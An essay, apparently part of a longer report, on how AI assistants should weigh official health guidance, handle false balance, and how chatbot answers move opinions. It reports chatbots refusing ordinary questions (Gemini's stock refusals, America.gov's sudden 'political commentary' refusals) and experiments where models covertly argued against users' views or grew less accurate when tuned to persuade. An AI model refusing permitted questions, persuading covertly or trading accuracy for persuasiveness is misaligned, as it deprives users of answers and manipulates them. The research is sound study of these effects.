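Official advice can also change quickly. On Friday 18 September 2020, the CDC posted guidance that described airborne particles as a common route of infection. It withdrew the page on the Monday, saying that a draft had been published by mistake, and on 5 October it acknowledged that airborne spread sometimes occurred. An assistant that repeated the CDC's website would have given different answers on the Sunday and the Tuesday, with no new evidence in between.

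### When the authorities disagree

Deference is harder to apply when there are several authorities, as there have been on American childhood vaccines since 2025. On 27 May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2026). He then dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines, and appointed replacements including prominent vaccine sceptics, according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026).

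In January 2026 the CDC announced a new childhood vaccine schedule without consulting the committee. The new schedule recommends six vaccines only for high-risk groups or after a discussion between parents and a clinician, instead of for every child, the Congressional Research Service explains in *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, kept its own schedule, which still covers 18 diseases, YubaNet reports.

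The federal government gives its main reasons in a White House executive order of 10 August 2026, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*. The order recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases. It cites an official assessment that found that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most comparable countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education, without mandates. The order also makes "maximal parental choice" an aim of federal programmes.

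The medical societies dispute both the reasoning and the procedure. Andrew Racine, the Academy's president, denied that the order rests on "gold-standard science" and said it would sow confusion, Fierce Pharma reports in *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations*. The Academy says it designs its recommendations for children living in the United States. Anders Hviid, a scientist at Denmark's public health institute, made a similar point about copying other countries. Truthout quotes him as saying that "public health is not one size fits all." According to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge, more than 210 medical, health and patient groups opposed the August order.

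The societies also went to court, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, most of Kennedy's appointments and the new committee's votes. Murphy called the failure to consult the committee "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee". According to History of Vaccines' account of the ruling, only about six of the fifteen new members had meaningful experience in the field. The government appealed. "A single district judge has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system," it complained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026).

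A federal judge in California let a coalition of states challenge the cuts to federal vaccine recommendations, Law360 reports in *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. The states had argued that the changes could raise their healthcare costs and force them to adjust their laws. The administration replies that they cannot show the kind of harm that would entitle them to sue. *NYS joins lawsuit seeking return of federal schedule for 7 childhood vaccines* (Asbury, 2026) reports that New York joined a lawsuit in October to restore the recommendations for seven vaccines. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) finds that many states are also separating their vaccine policies from federal advice.

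An assistant that deferred to the federal government would have told parents in December 2025 that every child should have a flu vaccine, in January that they should discuss it with a doctor, and in late March, once again, that every child should have it. The advice changed because of a comparison of national schedules and a court ruling, not because of a discovery about the vaccine. In August the assistant would also have had to choose between the president's order and the schedule. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) explains that the order cannot legally change the schedule, because only the CDC's director can do so, after an open meeting of the advisory committee.

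It is a fact that some other rich countries recommend fewer vaccines. Estimating how many American children would fall ill under a shorter schedule requires a forecast, which can't be made from other countries' schedules alone because diseases and access to doctors differ between countries. How far parents should be free to refuse is a value judgment on which no medical society has special authority. States decide by law which vaccines a child needs for school, as the order acknowledges.

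An assistant should not present the two sides of the debate over vaccines and autism as equal. Racine says that dozens of studies covering millions of people have found no link. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026. Yet the CDC changed its website in November 2025 to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, according to *Clown Show* (2025), a fiercely critical Techdirt article. An assistant that trusted the website because it was the CDC's would have given worse answers after the change.

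### A chatbot that answers from official sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot built to defer almost entirely to official sources. It is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the US government plans to let people use it to complete forms and applications starting in 2027.

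The launch of the US government's AI chatbot showed that an official source can contradict officials. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the chatbot contradicted President Trump about who won the 2020 election and confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. By the next morning it was refusing to answer some users' questions on these subjects, on the grounds that it did not provide "political commentary". Other users still got answers, and later that day Lotz did too. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it continued to contradict some of the president's other claims.

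Nobody outside the project can say why the answers changed. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the models might classify the questions as borderline political, so whether they answer is random. The two models may also behave differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause but said that the service's hidden instructions might also favour the president's views. Because the government has not published those instructions, users cannot tell whether a refusal is random or political.

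Health questions are a harder test because the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), an epidemiologist and infectious disease physician, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Her training meant she could judge the answers against the research and not only against the agencies' websites. That is the right comparison because a chatbot can quote its sources accurately and still mislead people if the sources are wrong.

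On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from officials who tell them to defer to experts. His example was the claim that vaccines prevent transmission, which officials did revise during the pandemic. But a chatbot that draws only on official sources cannot give a second opinion on official advice. It works well for questions such as how to renew a passport, where the government's answer is correct because the government makes the rule.

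### Measles questions in Pennsylvania

By early October, Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases in 2026, the most of any state. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) therefore asked ChatGPT questions a parent might ask, including whether to vaccinate, whether the vaccine causes autism and whether healthy food protects against measles. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes the results.

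ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination. It cited the CDC's advice to give two doses, which are 97% effective, and said the best evidence shows no link with autism. When the testers asked how to justify refusing the vaccine to a doctor, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions. It found a practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that accepting them doesn't mean signing exemptions.

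ChatGPT's answer was less satisfactory when the testers asked for key papers on the health risks of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but then listed none. Listing the papers with that distinction would have served a suspicious parent better, since a parent who gets no papers may conclude that the assistant is hiding something.

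This was an informal test of one product, without a scoring system or repeated trials, so we cannot use it to estimate how often ChatGPT gives good answers. It was also an easy case, because the CDC, the August order and the Academy all recommend measles vaccination for every child, and ChatGPT could defer to any of them and be right. Questions about hepatitis B or flu vaccines would have revealed much more about how ChatGPT responds when the authorities disagree.

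### Five things to check

Goldman's list and these episodes suggest five criteria for deciding how much weight to give official guidance. An assistant should apply them to each claim rather than to the agency as a whole, because the same agency can be right about measles and wrong about masks.

| Criterion | What to check | US mask advice, 29 February 2020 | White House vaccine order, 10 August 2026 |
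|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Do the cited studies support the claim as strongly as the body states it? | No. The trials were inconclusive but the claim was flat | Only in part. A comparison of countries does not measure the effect on American children |
| Date | Has important evidence or a new ruling appeared since? | Within five weeks, studies showed spread without symptoms | The order is recent, but a court had suspended the similar January schedule |
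| Independence | Does the body have another reason to say this, or control over its own advisers? | Officials also wanted to save masks for hospitals | The order also aims at parental choice, and Kennedy had replaced the advisers |
| Agreement | Do comparable bodies that did their own analysis agree? | The WHO agreed, but Hong Kong's experts favoured masks | Medical societies and many states disagree, though some countries recommend fewer vaccines |
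| Record of correction | Does the body admit errors and explain its changes? | The CDC changed its advice in April and cited new evidence | The CDC changed its autism page against the weight of the research |

Published evidence should count for most. The other criteria mainly help when the evidence is missing or too technical to assess quickly. A source's lack of independence does not show that its claim is false, but it is a reason to check whether someone without the same motive makes the same claim. This applies to both sides of the vaccine dispute. Kennedy has accused the Academy of serving vaccine makers that donate to it, and an assistant should take that seriously enough to check whether bodies without such donors reach the same conclusions.

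An assistant should also consider whether official bodies that agree reached their views independently. Many governments followed the WHO on masks and airborne spread, so their agreement in March 2020 was not fully independent evidence. The Czech government's decision to require masks from 19 March was more informative than another agency repeating the WHO's advice would have been, because it showed that officials could reach a different view from the same limited evidence.

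If guidance does well on all five criteria, the assistant can simply state it, with its source and date. If it fails one or two, the assistant should report the guidance and say what the weakness is. If it fails most of them, the assistant should give the evidence first, then what officials advise. The assistant should always state any rule that binds the user.

Suppose a Pennsylvania parent has heard about the August order, which recommends replacing the combined vaccine with three separate shots once they become available in the United States, and asks whether to wait for them. The assistant could answer, "No, because the separate shots aren't available here yet, and waiting would leave your child unprotected during an outbreak. The president's order recommends them for the future, but it doesn't change the current schedule, and both the government and the pediatricians' academy recommend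 measles vaccination for all children. The first dose is normally due at 12 to 15 months."

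## When to present both sides

An assistant could give the Pennsylvania parent a plain "no" because the authorities and the evidence agreed. Most questions in a live emergency are less settled, so it has good reasons to present more than one view.

### Why balance is attractive

People who ask about a disputed policy often want to think it through for themselves. A resident whose town closed its restaurants may know things the assistant does not, such as whether the neighbours will meet indoors instead, but can use that knowledge only if the assistant explains how each side reaches its conclusion. John Stuart Mill made the related argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that even when it is false, people understand the accepted view better if they have to defend it.

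Balance also helps people who disagree keep using the same assistant. Nobody elected the company that built it. If people who want restaurants open decide the assistant favors the other side, they may also stop asking it about hospital admissions.

An assistant can also be wrong. Suppose a million people ask which of two views is right, and the assistant correctly gives one of them a 70% chance. If it states only that view and everyone believes it, there is a 30% chance that it misleads all million. If it presents the views as equal and people split evenly, it is certain to mislead 500,000. The one-sided answer misleads fewer people on average (300,000), but a developer might still choose to present both views to avoid any chance of misleading everyone.

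The main objection to using balance as insurance is that it misleads many more people on average when the evidence is lopsided. If the better view has a 95% chance of being right, the one-sided answer misleads an average of 50,000 people in a million, while the evenly balanced answer still misleads 500,000. *A dangerous balancing act* (2019), an essay on science reporting, quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger's alternative of giving each side weight "according to the balance of evidence".

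An assistant could follow Rensberger by describing both views and saying how well supported each one is. This works only if readers pay attention to those assessments, and several psychologists have tested whether they do.

### What paired quotations do to readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) began with an experiment on film reviews. American volunteers saw tables showing how many critics had given each of ten films positive, mixed or negative reviews. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five. Some volunteers saw only the tables. Others also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, with labels explaining how Koehler had chosen them. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100.

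In all three versions of the experiment, which each recruited 195 to 301 people, volunteers who read the excerpts distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones less clearly than those who saw only the table. The excerpts should have made little difference, because everybody had the full count. The effect was small in the first two versions and larger in the third, where volunteers had to rate each excerpt before giving their estimate. In that version, excerpt readers estimated the good films at 84 on average, compared with 89 for the others.

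Koehler then repeated the test with 393 people and real economists' opinions. One statement held that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Of the economists on a standing panel, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. Volunteers who saw these percentages along with one comment from each side thought there was less agreement among the economists than did volunteers who saw only the percentages. Those who saw the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On questions that divided the economists, such as the minimum wage, the comments made little difference. It did not matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

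The shifts were modest, and Koehler deliberately chose subjects that few people feel strongly about. He also measured what participants thought the experts believed, not what participants believed themselves. Still, the design is close to what an assistant does when it writes "most researchers think X, but some argue Y" and then gives each view a paragraph, which makes the agreement on X seem weaker than "most" implies.

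### Whether stating the numbers helps

Numbers can still help, although Koehler's volunteers were misled despite having exact ones. Earlier studies that he reviews found that information about the weight of evidence reduces the effect of false balance but doesn't always remove it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, shown alongside falsely balanced coverage, cancelled the damage to people's understanding of what scientists think. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes similar results, in which readers gave contrarians less weight when told of the broad expert consensus.

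How a writer conveys the weight of evidence seems to matter. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, nearly all German students, a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. In some versions three advocates faced three opponents, and in others five advocates faced one. Watching the debate made people less willing to be vaccinated, and outnumbering the opponents did not reliably reduce this effect, even when all five advocates spoke.

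Students' intention to get vaccinated fell less if they read a short warning explaining false balance before the debate, though the benefit was small. Having an advocate rebut the opponent's specific claims helped more. In the two larger experiments, the warning explained about 4% and 2% of the variation in how far intentions changed, and the rebuttal explained about 8% and 13%.

This suggests that "97% of experts disagree" is a weak correction by itself. An assistant should also explain what is wrong with the minority's argument, and if it mentions a fringe view only because the user asked, it should say so.

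It is less certain whether stating a consensus changes anything beyond people's picture of expert opinion. Rode (2021) concludes that such messages raise perceived consensus on climate change but have mixed effects on belief and on support for action. Studies on vaccines conflict. *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) found a lasting effect on behaviour, while *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, based on experiments from December 2021, found no causal link between perceived consensus and support for vaccination. These mixed results are a bigger problem for a health campaign than for an assistant, which has done its job if it reports expert opinion accurately, even if the user then decides against the vaccine.

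### Two open letters, October 2020

Koehler could give exact percentages because somebody had polled the economists. In October 2020, nobody had comparable figures for the pandemic's most prominent scientific dispute.

On 4 October, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed the Great Barrington Declaration at a free-market think tank in Massachusetts. They argued that lockdowns were doing grave harm, above all to the young and the poor, and that people at low risk should resume normal life and build up immunity through infection while society shielded the old and the sick. They called this plan "focused protection".

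Ten days later *The Lancet* published a reply, the John Snow Memorandum, which called the idea of reaching immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". The memorandum accepted that lockdowns had damaged people's health, but argued that governments should hold down infections until vaccines arrived.

Both documents contained claims that a reader could check, at least in part.

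| Claim | Made in | State of the evidence in October 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old and infirm are over a thousand times likelier to die of the virus than the young | Declaration | Strong | Further studies confirmed a very steep rise with age |
| Lockdowns seriously harm health | Both | Early, but credible | Some 23 million children missed basic vaccines in 2020, 3.7 million more than in 2019, though the pandemic itself also disrupted clinics |
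| Society can shield vulnerable people while the virus spreads among everyone else | Declaration | Weak. In the US, nursing-home outbreaks tended to follow infection in the surrounding area | No country carried out the whole plan, and many care homes had deadly outbreaks that winter despite restrictions |
| There is no evidence that infection gives lasting immunity | Memorandum | Nobody had been able to follow patients for even a year | Protection against severe illness was still around 90% after 40 weeks, but Omicron reinfected many people |
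| Vaccines could arrive within months | Memorandum | Plausible. Several were in final trials | Pfizer and BioNTech announced strong results on 9 November |

The date of the vaccine mattered most. Someone who avoided infection in December 2020 could often be vaccinated before being exposed the following summer, so delaying infection saved lives. If vaccines had taken five years, delay would have achieved much less, and the Declaration's argument about the harm of waiting would have been considerably stronger. The Memorandum was right about the timing, although this could not have been certain when it was written.

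Their claim about immunity was weaker. Saying there was "no evidence" of lasting protection was technically accurate, because there had been no time to collect any, but many readers would have taken it to mean that protection probably did not last. American officials made the same mistake about masks.

Calling people "vulnerable" also involved an unstated choice about how much risk was enough to count. The Memorandum put vulnerable people at up to 30% of the population in some regions. That June, Clark and colleagues had estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that 22% of the world's people had a condition that raised their risk, but that only about 4% of the world's people would need hospital care if infected. Shielding 4% of a population is far easier than shielding 30%, and no one can decide where to set the threshold from the data alone.

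Much of the remaining disagreement depended on values. The Declaration put more emphasis on lost schooling, missed medical care and lost work, and the Memorandum on deaths and lasting illness. Each also claimed that its plan was better for society as a whole, which made the difference in values hard to see.

Counting supporters would not have helped. Both groups collected signatures online, and Sky News found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the Declaration's medical signatories. Even if every name were genuine, a petition would include only people who agree with it, while a panel like the one Koehler used also includes people who disagree.

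The official rank of each document's supporters was no better guide to its merits. Four days after the Declaration, Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health, emailed Fauci to call for "a quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. In 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job. An assistant that ranked the two documents by their supporters' positions would have changed its verdict that year without any new evidence about focused protection.

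If a user had asked in mid-October 2020 which document was right, a fair short answer might have been:

"I think the Memorandum is closer to right on the main practical question. The Declaration is right that the risk of death rises steeply with age and that lockdowns do real harm. But its plan depends on older people staying safe while the virus spreads around them, and so far nursing-home outbreaks have tended to follow local infections. Nobody knows yet how long immunity lasts. Delaying infections will save many lives if vaccines arrive within months, but the case for the Declaration gets stronger if they take years. How much schooling and work people should give up to prevent deaths is a question of values, so you could accept all of this and still want fewer restrictions than the Memorandum recommends."

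This answer gives both sides credit for specific claims but makes clear that one side has the stronger case overall. It also states what would change the assistant's mind. Later evidence would have largely supported the answer, and if the vaccine trials had failed, the user would have known which part to reconsider.

### Calling an open question closed

An assistant that guards only against false balance may wrongly dismiss a plausible claim. The best-known example concerns the origin of the virus.

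On 8 February 2021 Facebook, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, added the claim that the COVID-19 virus was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. The next day, the head of a WHO mission to Wuhan called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". But the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that week that all hypotheses remained open, and in March he said the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. On 14 May eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural jump from animals were both still viable explanations. On 26 May President Biden ordered a new intelligence review, and Facebook announced that it would stop removing the claim.

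Very little decisive evidence had appeared in those three and a half months. In February, Facebook had made a confident judgment that the evidence did not support, and it reversed that judgment when respectable people began to question it in public.

Part of the trouble was that people often treated several different claims as one. "The virus came from a laboratory" could mean that researchers accidentally released a natural virus they had collected, that they had altered the virus first, or that somebody built it as a weapon. Facebook's rule was about a man-made virus, so it did not cover the first possibility. American intelligence agencies agreed in August 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but disagreed about whether an accident had occurred. An assistant could have firmly rejected the weapon theory and treated the accident as an open question.

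Whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory is still an open question in 2026. Worobey and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2022 that the earliest known cases, including those with no known link to the market, clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, which supports an animal origin. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and Wuhan also has a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. In January 2025 the CIA shifted to favouring a research-related origin, with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared early genetic sequences and laboratory records it had requested.

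Since April 2025, a White House web page has presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. An assistant that deferred to health bodies in February 2021 and to the US government in 2025 would have been overconfident both times, first against a laboratory leak and then for it. A better answer today is that most published research favours an animal origin, that a laboratory accident remains possible, and that the missing Chinese records could change the balance of evidence.

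Premature verdicts can also persist after people retract them. In 2021 the *Washington Post* removed the word "debunked" from a February 2020 article about the laboratory theory, noting that nobody had determined the virus's origin. A model trained on copies of the original article would still learn that the idea was debunked. Developers should be wary of confident labels in text from the early weeks of an emergency, even in good newspapers.

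### How often chatbots create false balance

Two audits give some idea of how chatbots behave in practice. In the *BMJ Open* study behind the chemotherapy answers mentioned earlier, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional advice.

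The researchers looked in particular for false balance, which they described as "hedging language" that treated scientific and non-scientific information as equal (Ticong, 2026, *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*). The 50% also includes answers that were simply inaccurate or incomplete, so it is not a rate of false balance. The researchers also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary users would probably see fewer bad answers.

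Chatbots gave 40 highly problematic answers to open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, and nine to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. A list gives every item the same format and about the same space, so a useless remedy can look like a real option even with a warning at the top. Some chatbots also directed people to clinics that offered the alternative treatments, HealthDay reports.

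For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues questioned seven chatbot set-ups about conspiracy theories in November 2024, writing as a "casually curious" person who might have seen a rumour online. They asked about five old theories, such as the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and four new ones, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The researchers recorded "bothsidesing" when an answer put conspiracy claims next to verified information as if the two were equal.

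Most answers described the theory and then countered it with facts. Perplexity, an AI search engine, did this most consistently. Grok's "Fun Mode" did worst. When asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that the truth "remains elusive". Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. A refusal avoids false balance, but FitzGerald and colleagues point out that a dissatisfied user may then ask Grok.

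The chatbots countered the theories in 78% of answers to questions that assumed the theory was true and in 73% of answers to neutral questions. The gap is small, but it suggests that undecided people did not get firmer answers than believers. The chatbots were also weaker on recent claims about Trump than on old, famous theories. This finding matters more for a live emergency, because most of the rumours will be new. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies had built safeguards topic by topic, which no company can do for a rumour that has only just started.

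They found the most bothsidesing on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, where they treated the Warren Commission's conclusion that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone as the official account. But a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy, although other experts later rejected the sound recording it relied on. An answer that mentions this disagreement gives relevant history, so the result is less serious than it looks. Auditors who count every mention of a second view as a fault will push developers towards the error that Facebook made.

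Both audits tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones appear to do better on familiar myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected all eleven vaccine myths in the test, even when the user said they firmly believed them.

Sceptical users do not always push a model towards false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and none responded to scepticism by presenting settled science as one view among several. Meta's Llama model asserted the consensus on climate change more strongly to sceptics. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker, and its statements of basic climate facts also weakened over five turns of mounting pressure. A developer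 who tests only one subject or only the first reply could miss these problems.

### When to list, weigh or reject

The right treatment depends on the claim, so one answer may need all three. An assistant should list views without ranking them when the dispute is about values, such as how much schooling to give up to prevent a death. It can also do so when the evidence is too thin to favour any view, but then it should say so. Saying "experts disagree" suggests that each side has good evidence, and early in an emergency neither may have any.

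When the evidence favours one view but a well-informed person could still hold another, the assistant should weigh the two. Focused protection was such a case in October 2020, and the origin of the COVID-19 virus still is. The assistant should begin with the likelier view, say roughly how much likelier it is, and name the evidence that could make the other view likelier. It should explain the less likely view fully enough to be understood, usually in less than half the answer, and show where it is weak instead of relying on how many experts reject it.

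An assistant should say that a claim is wrong when several independent kinds of evidence contradict it and no evidence that could realistically turn up would rescue it. The claim that vaccines cause autism meets this test. The claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident did not meet it in February 2021, because investigators had not seen the records that might have confirmed it. When a claim meets the test, the assistant should put the correction first, answer the specific argument the user has heard, and be willing to discuss why people believe the claim.

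The speaker's office or party should not affect whether an assistant presents both sides of a claim, and developers can check this with mirrored prompts that change only the speaker. In September 2025 President Trump warned that taking paracetamol during pregnancy could cause autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026), a review of the episode, criticises news outlets for presenting his warning and the scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. An assistant should have told a pregnant user about the warning, since she would probably hear of it anyway. It should then have said that the best studies had not shown that paracetamol causes autism, and that an untreated fever has its own risks.

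## How far one assistant's answers can move a public

A pregnant user who reads a careful answer about paracetamol may ignore it. If most people did that, an assistant's choice between balance, deference and its own judgment would matter much less. Researchers have measured how much chatbots change opinions and behaviour in several large experiments. The effects range from almost nothing to very large, mainly because the experiments put people in very different situations.

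### When a chatbot tries to persuade

The largest experiments tested chatbots instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, remained.

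Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the participant's personal details added less than half a point. An ordinary health answer full of figures therefore resembles the most persuasive text in these experiments, even if the assistant's developer never meant to persuade anyone.

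Most of the models' claims (81%) were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to make facts up did not make it more convincing, so the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Perhaps a model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. A developer who rewards convincing answers in training may make a model less accurate without intending to.

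### Slanted answers and ordinary ones

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a model that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as mayor and divided money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

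Participants who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who didn't. In a second task, about obscure subjects such as a 1900 wildlife law, even the neutral model moved members of both parties towards the liberal position on topics that liberals tend to support. Instructing a model to be neutral therefore does not guarantee a neutral effect.

The experiment on defence spending described earlier found smaller shifts. On an eight-point scale, Wise and colleagues measured an average fall of 0.44 after conversations with a chatbot that favoured cuts, a rise of 0.18 with one that favoured increases, and a fall of 0.25 with a neutral one. They also reported a backfire effect, because 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot favouring cuts came to want more spending. But 9 of 35 conservatives did the same after talking with the neutral chatbot, so the evidence of backfire is weak.

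The closest experiment to everyday use is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). In it, 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had no instructions to persuade. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. These shifts were smaller than in experiments where models try to persuade, and tended to match the direction of shifts in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and then votes again. That agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that people moved towards the truth.

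Hewitt and colleagues also found that the six models had very similar effects. A user who distrusts one assistant and switches to another may well end up with much the same opinion.

### From opinions to actions

Changing an answer on a survey is easier than changing what someone does. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies, so the 16-point difference is a better measure of the effect than the 75.6% figure. More than 60% of participants followed even advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, although they had told everyone to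 treat the advice with caution. Following the personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies.

Trials on vaccination give mixed results. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reports a trial from May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in which 716 British adults who were against the vaccines or neutral about them received scripted questions and answers. The share who intended to refuse vaccination fell from 53% to 44%. Letting participants choose the questions made no difference, which suggests that the information mattered more than the interaction. However, every participant received information, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall would have happened without it.

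Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in China, with 2,671 parents, to a purpose-built chatbot or the usual health promotion. The vaccine protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the others. The chatbot had no clear effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate. About three quarters were willing from the start, so it probably helped some of them act on a decision they had already made.

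A trial of 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It compared three minutes of conversation with GPT-4o, instructed to encourage vaccination, with three minutes of reading official leaflets. Both raised parents' intention to vaccinate, the leaflets by at least as much as the chatbot. After 45 days the chatbot's effect had disappeared, but the leaflets still had a modest effect. Neither led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated.

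These two trials conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese parents who did not get the chatbot got nothing new, while Sehgal and colleagues compared their chatbot with good written material that parents had to keep on screen. Outside a trial, few people spend three minutes reading a leaflet, so an assistant could still reach many parents whom a leaflet would not.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

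In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use an assistant for whatever they liked. They built the assistant, with web search and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks starting on 5 August 2026.

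For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without these instructions. The last 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

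Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also turned one survey item about a $1,500 monthly payment into a yes-or-no vote. On that measure, the covert argument shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

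The difference arose mainly because the topic seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a subject connected to jobs and money, and halfway through had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings.

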